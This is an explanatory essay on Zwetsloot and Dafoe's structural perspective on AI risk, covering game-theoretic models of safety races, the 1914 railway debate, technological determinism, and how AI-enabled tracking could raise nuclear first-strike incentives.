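# Incentives as a source of AI risk: Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective

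## The 2019 article and the two kinds of risk it set out to supplement

Analysts who take a structural perspective on AI risk study how artificial intelligence could cause harm by changing what people, companies and governments have reason to do, and how existing incentives affect the way they build and use it. They focus mainly on harms that can occur when every machine works as designed and nobody intends harm. For instance, a company might shorten its safety tests because its competitors have shortened theirs.

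Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe named the structural perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published on February 11, 2019, on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, with research affiliations at Georgetown and Oxford. Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford and directed the Center for the Governance of AI, part of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. He had previously studied the causes of war and peace and the role of technology in history.

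When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their 2019 article, nearly 20 national AI plans were in place, and they pointed to three newer initiatives. Canada and France had launched an International Panel on AI, modelled on the body that assesses climate research for governments. The US Congress had created a National Security Commission on AI. The Pentagon had asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, to draft ethical principles for military AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe welcomed that many such initiatives had a mandate to reduce risk, but they worried that policymakers would consider too few problems and too few solutions, because most analysts sorted the risks of AI into accidents and misuse.

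### Accident risk and misuse risk

Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. The standard example is a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already given a more technical definition for machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make another implementation error.

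The remedies are mostly technical too. Researchers try to make systems interpretable, which roughly means that people have some insight into how the algorithm behaves, and robust, so that an error or an unfamiliar situation does not end in catastrophic failure. Both aims become more urgent as companies put AI into vehicles and energy systems, where failures do more harm, and as the systems become too complex for anyone to foresee how they will fail.

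Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples include deepfakes, which are realistic but synthetic photos, video or audio. People could use deepfakes to disrupt politics or to automate phishing, in which messages trick readers into giving up passwords or money. Another example is drones, because better hardware, navigation and target recognition had raised fears of an improvised bomb that could find its own way to a victim.

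People who focus on misuse stress that AI is "dual-use", meaning that the same capability can serve good and bad ends. They therefore propose keeping powerful capabilities away from people who would abuse them, for example by reviewing AI research for dangers before publication. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the best-known report on the subject, came out a year before the Lawfare article, and Dafoe was one of its 26 authors.

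In their 2019 article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted a structural perspective to complement the accident and misuse perspectives, not to attack either from outside. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had also treated accidents as one class of problem among several, and had opened their paper by supporting work on economics and policy.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that analysts of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too. Governments and companies write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology, and punish culpable individuals to deter others. The chain is often much longer, and its earlier links may offer better places to intervene.

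Suppose someone floods a social network with machine-written falsehoods. The immediate cause is that person's decision, but in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone point to earlier pressures that spread the tools, since researchers may gain reputation by releasing their models or may have to publish their methods. Punishing one propagandist leaves those pressures in place, and the next can use the same tools.

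Of the three initiatives, the complaint fits the Pentagon's best. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board approved five principles, which the U.S. Department of Defense summarised in *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). They require that people exercise judgment and remain responsible for military AI, that the department avoid unintended bias, that its experts understand the systems, that engineers test them for reliability, and that operators be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. All five concern the department's own staff and machines, so they do not cover a rival state's reaction to a system that works perfectly.

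The other two bodies had wider remits. The international panel's mandate, published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, included geopolitical developments and the future of work. Congress told the American commission to examine international competition and cooperation as well as the risks of military use. The commission treated competition largely as something for the United States to win, calling its recommendations "a strategy for winning the AI era" in its *Final Report*.

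### Structure and agency

Social scientists use "structure" for the lasting arrangements that limit or steer people's choices, and "agency" for people's capacity to act and choose for themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" to mean the environment and incentives that actors face when making decisions, as opposed to the actors' own motives and competence.

If a teacher grades on a curve, saying that a student's essay was better than nine-tenths of the others explains its top mark more accurately than saying that it was well argued. The more accurate explanation depends on facts about the whole class. Haslanger's *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2014) examines how explanations of this kind work in the social sciences. Discussing Haslanger's account, Sterken distinguishes an action's triggering causes, which set it off, from its structuring causes, which created the conditions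 for the trigger to have that effect.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe make a similar point using the example of an avalanche. It may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than to ask which event set the snow moving.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe turn the contrast into a practical test by asking what would have happened if one actor had behaved differently. It is natural to think that a change in one malicious person's motives or access would have prevented a case of misuse, and that a more patient, competent or cautious engineer would have prevented an accident. Someone who takes the structural perspective starts by assuming that in many situations neither change would make much difference to the level of risk.

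### A collective action problem in one table

That assumption could be true even though harm always comes about through somebody's decisions. The easiest way to see how is through a collective action problem, in which each actor's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used no formal model, but they concluded that dealing with structural causes of risk will require collective action, both within and between countries.

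Later in 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied a standard game theory model to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. In the model, two companies are working on similar systems. Each can "cooperate" by keeping its investment in safety and other responsible development at an acceptable level, or "defect" by letting that investment fall. The table below shows illustrative payoffs. Each cell lists company A's payoff first and company B's second, and higher numbers are better.

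| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for B. So both companies defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. If only A then switches to cooperating, the companies move to the top right cell, where A gets 0 and B is still cutting corners.

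This game is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines its simplest form by the order of four payoffs:

T > R > P > S

T is the temptation to defect while the other player cooperates (5 in the table), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Any four numbers in the same descending order produce the same result. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so the argument does not depend on malice or on a mistake about the other side.

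Askell and colleagues use a somewhat broader definition of a collective action problem, in which it is enough that each actor expects to do better by defecting, given what it thinks the others will do. This brings in trust. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's cooperating. With the numbers above, the expected payoffs to A are:

- cooperating: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- defecting: 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

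Defecting is better for every value of *p*, so trust does not help. But suppose customers avoid a company whose rival is known to be safer, so that defecting alone brings 2 instead of 5. The value of defecting falls to 1 + *p*, and cooperating is better once *p* is above one half. Two companies that trust each other will now both invest in safety, while two that do not will both cut it and get 1 each, as before. Mistrust is then enough to produce the bad result, even though neither company would want to exploit a cooperative rival.

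Most real cases involve more than two actors. Game theorists often model these with a public goods game, in which each player decides whether to contribute to a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. Suppose ten players have one unit each and the pot triples. A player who contributes a unit gets back only 0.3 of it, so each player does better by keeping the unit. Yet all ten would end up with 3 units each if everyone contributed, compared with 1 each if no one did. If only one player contributes, everyone's share rises by 0.3 and the contributor loses 0.7 overall. The single-agent counterfactual gives a weak result here because one player's contribution is a small part of the total.

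The table simplifies by showing a single decision, whereas companies and states deal with each other repeatedly and can reward or punish what the other did last time. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in 1950, and the two did not settle into constant defection. Askell and colleagues accept that a one-off game is likely to make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are. Some of their other simplifications tend to make cooperation look easier than it is. They assume each company can see what the other is doing, but in practice it may be hard to tell whether a competitor is keeping an agreement. They also treat defection as a deliberate choice, though a company may neglect safety without foreseeing the consequences.

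### The article's two questions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe organised their analysis around two questions. The first is how AI affects structure, that is, whether it could shift political, social and economic conditions in ways that push decision-makers, even competent and well-intentioned ones, towards harmful or risky choices. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, where a state might come to fear that a rival could find and destroy its weapons.

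Zwetsloot and Dafoe then ask how structure affects decisions about AI, and whether existing incentives are important causes of harms that at first look like ordinary accidents or misuse. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Such a crash can be both an accident and a product of commercial pressure, which is one reason later writers have disagreed over whether "structural risk" is a separate category.

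## The argument that technology causes harm by changing incentives

Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not number their premises, but their reasoning has four steps:

1. A new technology changes the payoffs of the choices that people, companies and governments face.
2. The changed payoffs move some of them towards risky choices, even if they are competent and mean well.
3. Changing one actor's behaviour then leaves the level of risk almost unchanged.
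4. A policy that aims to reduce the risk must therefore also act on the incentives.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use cyber operations as one example. Many analysts worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders. If it does, a government that only wants to protect itself has more reason to break into a rival's networks in peacetime to see what the rival is preparing. The rival finds the intruders, cannot tell whether they came to spy or to sabotage, and does the same in return. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. A single government that stayed out of foreign networks might make itself less safe and would do little to reassure the others.

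The same steps can cause harm outside security. AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell, so a company that does neither gives up more money than before, and people lose privacy. AI may also bring increasing returns to scale, meaning a company gets more output from each unit of input as it grows. Large companies could then undercut small ones until few sellers remain.

### Five questions about payoffs

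Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested five questions to ask about a new technology. Each concerns a different payoff, and payoffs include the losses an actor expects to suffer or avoid.

| Question | Payoff that changes |
|---|---|
| Does the technology blur the line between attack and defence? | The payoff of restraint. A state that waits loses more if a rival's apparently defensive preparations turn out to be an attack. |
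| Does it create capabilities that serve good and bad ends and spread easily? | The payoff of holding back. A developer that keeps a capability private gives up income or prestige, and prevents little harm if others can soon copy it. |
| Does it increase uncertainty or misunderstanding? | The expected payoff of any choice that depends on what others will do. Preparing for the worst becomes more attractive. |
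| Does it open new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance? | The payoff of the harmful or less safe choice. The actor keeps the gain while other people bear much of the cost. |
| Does it make competition look more winner-take-all? | The difference between coming first and coming second, and so the cost of any delay. |

The game between two AI companies shows how much a change of this kind can matter. When customers avoided a company whose rival was known to be safer, defecting alone brought 2, and investing in safety was the better choice for A if it thought B more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose that a new technology makes the market more winner-take-all, so that defecting alone brings 2.8. With *p* again as the probability that B cooperates, the expected payoffs to A are:

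- cooperating: 3*p*
- defecting: 2.8*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 1.8*p*

Cooperating is now better only if *p* is above 1/1.2, or about 83%. Two companies that are each 70% confident that the other will cooperate would invest in safety before the change and cut that investment afterwards, even though their motives and trust stay the same. If defecting alone brought 3 or more, no amount of trust would make cooperating the better choice.

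Making attack and defence harder to tell apart has a similar effect, but it changes a different payoff in the table. If defecting alone still brings 2 but cooperating alone brings −2 instead of 0, cooperating is worth 5*p* − 2 and defecting is worth 1 + *p*, so A needs to be more than 75% confident that the other side will cooperate. The numbers are invented, but in general a moderate change in payoffs can end cooperation between actors who have not themselves changed.

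### Do people have to follow the payoffs?

Many sociologists and historians of technology would object to the first premise. Social constructivists study closely how people develop technology, and they find designers with competing ideas, dead ends, and decisions that could have gone another way. In their view, technology has no fixed consequences because people decide what to build and how to use it. Dafoe, who began his doctorate in a Cornell department with this outlook, discussed the objection in a February 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Some critics now apply this objection to AI. They say that treating advanced AI as bound to arrive with certain properties deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something else.

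The first premise is compatible with much of this, because it requires only that people's choices have different payoffs once the technology exists, with laws, habits and rivals held the same. The size of the difference depends on those laws and habits. The fourth premise depends on this, since regulation couldn't help if the technology alone determined the payoffs.

A critic could also accept that payoffs change but deny that they explain what people do. A general can refuse to strike first, and an engineer can refuse to release an unsafe product, so the critic might blame their judgement or character when they go ahead. But good judgement does not always lead to caution. Dafoe's *AI Governance*, a 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, uses a model in which rational leaders who understand their situation still accept a great deal of risk.

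In the model, a war of attrition, two players compete for a prize by raising the level of risk until one gives up, and both bear the risk they have run. Dafoe treats this as equivalent to an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays. If each player privately values the prize at some number *v* between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, then the best bid in a sealed-bid auction of this kind against an opponent who reasons the same way is *v*²/2. The average bid is then 1/6, one third of the average valuation of 1/2.

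Dafoe applies the result to a race for a decisive technology. Suppose leaders think winning would be as much better than the status quo as the status quo is better than nuclear war. They should then be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. That figure comes from an average, so some leaders would accept a higher risk. In the formula above, a player with the highest possible valuation bids one half.

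Dafoe expects real races to be worse than those in the model, because leaders may be overconfident, misjudge dangers that nobody has experienced, or each believe that their own side is behaving more safely than the other. But better advice could reduce these failures of judgement without changing the payoffs. The second premise is most plausible as the claim that changed payoffs make risky choices more likely among many actors, while leaving each actor some room to decide.

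### Ten hikers on a slope

Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave no figures for their avalanche example, but invented ones make the third premise easier to judge. If ten hikers cross a snowy slope and each has an independent 20% chance of setting off a slide, the chance that none of them does is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

| Change | Calculation | Chance of a slide |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ | 89% |
| One hiker stays at home | 1 − 0.8⁹ | 87% |
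| A gentler slope cuts each hiker's chance to 5% | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |

Removing one hiker lowers the risk by less than three percentage points, while the gentler slope more than halves it. Eight of the ten hikers would have to stay home to lower the risk as much on the steep slope. If someone else replaces the hiker who stays home, the risk remains at 89%. That can easily happen in a market, where competitors may take over the customers of a company that withdraws.

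The result depends on the hikers being alike. Suppose one reckless hiker has a 90% chance of setting off a slide and the other nine have a 1% chance each. The total risk is 91%, and it falls to 9% if the reckless hiker stays at home. Dafoe believes that individuals sometimes matter this much. He told 80,000 Hours that much depends on the ideas and character of a few people at pivotal moments, and he gave this as a reason for joining Google DeepMind, where he could advise its leaders from the inside.

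Zwetsloot and Dafoe claimed only that the third premise holds "in many situations", so anyone who applies it has to show that the actors in that case are numerous and similar, or that others would readily replace them. Dafoe's 2022 chapter describes an intermediate case, in which one side drops out of a dangerous race and the other may become more ambitious or aggressive as a result. The overall risk usually still falls, but by less than the direct effect would suggest.

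The main difficulty with the fourth premise is that even if incentives explain most of the danger, it does not follow that anyone can change them. Restricting what people can do may be easier. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted that new norms and institutions require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor them and political means to punish those who cross them. They added that even these do not guarantee success.

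Zwetsloot and Dafoe replied that acting on incentives is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. Dafoe later compared society to a system that may push back with equal force when people try to move it, so working against a strong incentive can be wasted effort. This is a reason to look at the incentives before choosing a policy, though in some cases it will still be better to restrain a particular person or repair a particular machine.

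### Railways and the outbreak of war in 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated their argument with the First World War. In 1914 the armies of continental Europe depended on railways to gather their soldiers and carry them to railheads near the border, from which they marched. According to Ham's *War by train timetable*, the historian David Stevenson estimated that France alone needed 10,000 trains to mobilise. Because the schedules interlocked, governments had to decide quickly and could not easily mobilise only part of an army. Each also had reason to fear that the enemy's trains would arrive first. Waiting became risky in a crisis, even for a government that only wanted to defend itself.

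The best-known version of this account is the British historian A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969). According to The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, Taylor suggested that nobody could stop a railway plan in motion without unravelling the whole process and losing the opportunity. The same page gives an alternative explanation, that the European powers' conflicting alliances caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst. Writing about the rivalry between France and Germany in *The Great Train Race*, Mitchell (1992) accepts that railways may not have led directly to war, but argues that they clearly quickened international competition.

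Political scientists have described the incentive more exactly. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, distinguishes a pre-emptive war, in which a state moves because moving first brings an advantage, from a preventive war, in which it attacks now to avoid a harder fight later. In his account the incentive to pre-empt depends on three things:

- how secretly a state can mobilise or attack
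- how far a secret move would shift the balance of forces
- how much valuable territory that shift would allow the state to take or hold

There is no advantage in going first if secrecy is impossible, or if a shift in forces would not help anyone conquer territory. When the advantage is large, states hide their plans and grievances to avoid provoking an attack, which makes diplomacy harder. Van Evera counts Russia's mobilisations in 1914 as attempts to forestall mobilisation by others.

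Van Evera argues that railways strengthened defenders, as did machine guns and barbed wire, although railways might seem to increase the second item on this list because they moved large forces quickly. The danger came from a widespread false belief that attackers had the advantage. The French general Ferdinand Foch, for instance, imagined 2,000 men attacking 1,000. If every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and this margin grows to 10,000 if every man fires ten times a minute. Foch concluded that better guns help the attacker, but he overlooked that men behind cover are much harder to hit than men running towards them.

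If Van Evera is right, the first premise should be that people respond to the payoffs they believe a technology has created. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording allows for this, since they ask in their last question whether a technology makes competition "appear" to be winner-take-all. Correcting mistaken beliefs would then be another possible remedy. European governments might have reduced the danger by learning the right lessons from the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, without changing their railways.

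Another doubt is that railways cannot by themselves explain why war came in 1914, since they already existed during earlier Balkan crises that governments managed without a general war. The moderator of *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a Cambridge University Press discussion among historians, pointed to those crises and noted that some historians now describe the war as improbable. But railways could have made war more likely without causing one in every crisis. If each crisis carried a 20% chance of war, three in a row would still pass peacefully about half the time. The peaceful outcomes are therefore weak evidence that the danger was low, though the same reasoning makes a structural explanation hard to test with a handful of cases.

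Historians disagree most sharply about motives. In *New Light on 1914?*, Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017) debated how far Germany was responsible. Trachtenberg doubts that military timetables overwhelmed diplomacy. The powers gave very little thought to what a settlement might contain. He also sees military pressure and diplomacy as inseparable, because the danger of war made states willing to compromise. But he finds that German, Russian and French leaders all thought in terms of preventive war, which would fit an explanation based on their shared situation.

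Dale Copeland and Stephen Schuker reject that parallel. Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it wanted to fight before Russia became too strong. In his account, France and Russia mobilised because they thought war was only days away. If he is right, a change in one government's aims might have prevented the war, and the third premise fails in the case Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose to illustrate their perspective.

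The railways may still have mattered in that version of events, but through a slower mechanism. Russia was building strategic railways as part of a rearmament programme that would peak in 1917. A better Russian network would have made a later war harder for Germany. That is a motive for preventive war, and it does not depend on mobilisation being impossible to stop once it had begun. Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate, thinks the German leaders' fears do not look unreasonable.

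Jervis also writes that when he teaches the prisoner's dilemma in his introductory class on world politics, a student occasionally asks who put the people in this situation. The question is worth asking about 1914, because particular governments had made the alliances, written the war plans and laid the track. The structure leaders faced in July was partly the result of those earlier choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the railways only a contributing factor and acknowledged that scholars still debate their importance. The evidence supports that modest claim better than it supports Taylor's.

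### How the argument differs from technological determinism

The claim that railways helped to cause a war may sound like technological determinism, a family of theories in which technology follows its own logic and society adapts to it. Langdon Winner, for example, wrote about technology as an autonomous force. Jacques Ellul argued that people do make choices, but under pressure to choose whatever works best. By the time Dafoe began his doctorate, scholars mostly used "determinism" as a criticism.

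In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe tried to defend part of technological determinism by supplying a mechanism. Summarising it for 80,000 Hours, he cited an old saying that technology merely "opens the door" and added that military and economic competition then forces people through. A group that adopts an advantageous technology gains resources, and other groups must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over long periods, the ways of living that compete well survive, whether or not anyone wanted them.

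Dafoe thinks this also explains why scholars disagree. Those who study a single workshop or committee see people making choices, because open war is rare at that scale, while those who study centuries see trends that individuals hardly affect.

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years. In his account, the government gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. After some 15 years of upheaval, Japan began learning Western industry as fast as it could. The Japanese could reject the technology only while stronger states left them alone.

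Some statistical evidence supports the same mechanism. *Technological Change and the International System* draws on more than 90,000 observations of how quickly countries adopted twenty technologies over the past two centuries. According to a summary by PoliSciData, countries adopted technology faster when power was spread more widely among states and competition between them was stronger. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in adoption. This supports the claim that competition speeds up adoption, but it does not show that competition causes harm, because adoption is often beneficial.

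The structural argument about AI is narrower than Dafoe's theory of history. It concerns the chance of harm in a particular situation, and it assumes that people can alter the payoffs through laws or agreements. Under strict determinism, such policies would achieve nothing. Dafoe's theory is less strict because the strength of competition varies. For example, the sea protected Japan for two centuries, and he believes military competition has declined a good deal in the modern era.

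His theory casts doubt on one alternative to changing incentives, which is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Engineers could have invented the seatbelt before the car, and Dafoe sees AI safety research as a similar attempt to have the protection ready early. But anyone who wants to steer technology this way has to find two workable paths and predict which would have better consequences. Companies are already searching for the next workable step because finding it is so profitable, and a technology's long-term effects are extremely hard to foresee.

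### How it differs from an ordinary externality

Economists use the term "negative externality" for harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The usual example is factory smoke. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda published the year before the Lawfare article, Dafoe (2018) described the main catastrophic risks from AI, including war between great powers, in these terms. He argued that the right institutions could greatly reduce the risks.

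A factory owner may save money by polluting, regardless of what neighbouring factories do. A tax equal to the damage would correct the owner's incentive, and each factory that cut its emissions would reduce the smoke by its own share. In a race between companies, by contrast, one company's decision changes the others' incentives. A tax on a single developer might only let a competitor take its place. A race can also harm the competitors themselves, as in the war of attrition, a game in which players use up resources they would all have preferred to keep.

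The two ideas overlap, since anything that improves one competitor's chance of winning reduces the others' chances, which is also an externality. The structural argument also covers how actors respond to each other and how technology changes those responses.

Dafoe connects the two in his 2022 chapter by asking whether an existing institution has the authority and competence to deal with everyone an externality affects. The main externality of self-driving cars is the danger to other road users, and national traffic agencies already have roughly the right remit. Military competition between great powers crosses borders, and no institution has authority over the states involved.

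### Dafoe's later versions

Dafoe returned to the idea in 2020, using the example of the combustion engine. The engine contributed to urban sprawl, fast mechanised invasions, strategic bombers and climate change, and it is hard to blame any of these on the negligence or malice of one person or group. He also defended paying attention to distant causes by comparing them to smoking, since a policy that reduces smoking may save more people from cancer than further investment in chemotherapy.

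The 2019 article had mostly described a perspective, but in the 2022 chapter Dafoe wrote of "structural risk" from competition. He also extended the argument beyond safety. Whenever something of value conflicts with performance in a high-stakes contest, competitors have a reason to sacrifice it. Dafoe called this process "value erosion" and named privacy and relative equality as possible examples of what could be sacrificed. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had prepared an argument of this kind for an appearance before Congress, planning to answer any proposal to break up the company by saying that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

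One objection to value erosion is that people have become healthier, richer and freer over the past two centuries, despite constant competition and rapid technological change. Dafoe replies that earlier revolutions benefited people less, and that life did not obviously improve after people took up farming. He suggests that people fared better after the Industrial Revolution because machines made human labour more productive, so states and companies gained by having educated and free workers. AI could reverse that incentive if it replaces more labour than it makes more productive, and if governments come to depend less on their citizens' support.

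Dafoe presents this as a possibility that needs much more research. Because values would erode gradually, people might notice the problem and coordinate a response more easily than they would in a sudden catastrophe. But too few people might pay attention to such a slow change until the new arrangements are hard to undo.

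## AI and the incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing governments' incentives comes from nuclear strategy. A nuclear-armed state deters attacks by threatening to retaliate, and the threat works only if enough of its weapons would survive an attack. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack has second-strike capability. A counterforce strike is meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them.

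States protect their weapons from counterforce strikes in different ways. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and also has bombers. Britain relies entirely on submarines. Russia and China put some of their missiles on mobile launchers, large trucks that move between hiding places.

In the 1950s many politicians and scholars believed that two nuclear-armed rivals would automatically deter each other. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, questioned whether both sides having the weapons was enough for deterrence. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained the difficulty in *The Strategy of Conflict* by comparing nuclear weapons to revolvers in the Old West. Either of two gunfighters could kill the other with a revolver, but it did not guarantee that both would die, so each had a reason to shoot first. If both could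 count on living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by shooting first.

Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) notes that such stability does not rule out war. A government may still choose war if it believes that a rival is threatening its core interests.

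This goal leads to some unusual preferences. Schelling thought Americans should perhaps find missile submarines reassuring, even Soviet ones, because a state whose weapons are safe has less reason to use them early. The US Navy still had to look for ways to detect submarines, since the Soviet Union might find a way first, but he suggested that Americans should also hope no reliable method existed. AI might help to develop one by making submarines easier to detect.

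### From better tracking to pressure to escalate

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's mechanism has three steps:

1. AI improves a state's ability to collect and process data, so it can follow a rival's submarines, missiles and command systems much more closely.
2. The rival comes to fear that a surprise attack could destroy these forces and leave it unable to retaliate.
3. In a crisis, this fear puts pressure on the rival to escalate first, even if it only wants to defend itself.

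AI could raise the risk of war without being used in the fighting. It could change a government's situation so that, out of fear, the government orders people to launch decades-old missiles. Escalation can also begin with a step short of a nuclear attack, such as moving launchers out of their bases or disabling a rival's satellites. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the scenario as an illustration and left open how plausible it was.

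### The first-strike threshold

A simple calculation shows how strong the pressure could be. Suppose a government believes there is a probability *p* that its rival will attack. Let W be its payoff from peace, F its payoff from striking first and L its payoff from being struck. Waiting is then worth (1 − *p*)W + *p*L on average, so the government does better by striking first if:

F > (1 − *p*)W + *p*L

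This is the same as:

*p* > (W − F)/(W − L)

Suppose a government values peace at 0 and being struck at −100. If its rival has a secure second strike, starting a war is almost as bad as being struck, say −95, so the government should wait unless it is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. If AI then allows it to find and destroy most of the rival's weapons, so that striking first is worth −40, the threshold falls to 40%. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50% would have waited before but would now strike, though it prefers peace to war in both cases.

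The frightened state in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scenario is in a different position, because AI has exposed that state's forces but not necessarily its rival's. After a disarming strike it would have to accept the attacker's terms, so its payoff from being struck falls to, say, −120.

| Situation | F | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' forces are secure | −95 | −100 | 95% |
| Only the rival's forces are vulnerable | −40 | −100 | 40% |
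| Only the state's own forces are vulnerable | −95 | −120 | 79% |
| Both sides' forces are vulnerable | −40 | −120 | 33% |

A state that is merely vulnerable still has a high threshold, since its own first strike would be nearly suicidal. Most of the added pressure on it comes through *p*. It knows its rival's threshold is now much lower, so it has reason to think an attack more likely. It may also prefer lesser forms of escalation to an all-out attack. The danger is greatest when both sides can find each other's weapons.

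A crisis also lowers the value of waiting. If a government expects to lose 20 by backing down, W becomes −20. If both sides have secure forces, the threshold falls only from 95% to 94%. If only the rival's forces are vulnerable, it falls from 40% to 25%. So a state could feel no pressure to strike for years and then suddenly feel it during a dispute over something else.

### Schelling's account of reciprocal fear

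Each side's estimate of *p* depends partly on what it thinks the other side fears. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could build on each other until two states that preferred peace went to war. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot for the same reason.

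In Schelling's first model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 20% for each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

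With these payoffs, the threshold is a 50% chance of attacking by mistake. If both sides are below it, both can see that neither has enough reason to attack, and thinking about each other's fears doesn't add to the danger. But one state above the threshold is enough to make both attack. If one side has an 80% chance of attacking by mistake and the other 20%, the more reliable side has to strike first to protect itself. The other side knows this and attacks too.

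Schelling did find a gradual spiral when he added warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given amount of money, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A state that becomes more afraid will accept more false alarms to avoid missing an attack. That makes it more likely to launch by mistake, so its rival has more to fear and usually adjusts its own system in the same way. Schelling recognised the result as a prisoner's dilemma. The states would be safer if both made their systems less sensitive, but neither wants to do so alone.

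Better tracking could start this spiral even if it gave no state the ability to win a war, because a state that worries about losing its weapons will demand less evidence before it uses them. AI might also improve warning systems, but Schelling cautioned that technical improvements to them do not always help, since some would lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

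Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed the question with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. They named three ways to remove a rival's second-strike capability:

- destroying its whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike"
- disabling the command and communications networks that it would use to order a launch
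- building missile defences strong enough to stop its retaliation

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think AI could help with each of these, but they doubt that it will end nuclear deterrence. Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, with considerable distortion. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites used to look for surface wakes. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones or sensors, some in waters where a rival could sabotage them.

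The defender can also respond, often cheaply, by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, hanging netting over roads or building dummy launchers. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's. Advanced AI may even favour the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

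An attacker that relied on destroying the arsenal would need almost total success, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a state has 12 submarines at sea and the attacker can find each one with 95% reliability, the chance of finding all 12 is 0.95¹², or about 54%, assuming the searches succeed or fail independently. To be 95% sure of finding them all, the attacker would have to find each one with about 99.6% reliability. If the state also has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker can find each launcher with 99% reliability and each submarine with 95%, the chance of finding everything is about 20%.

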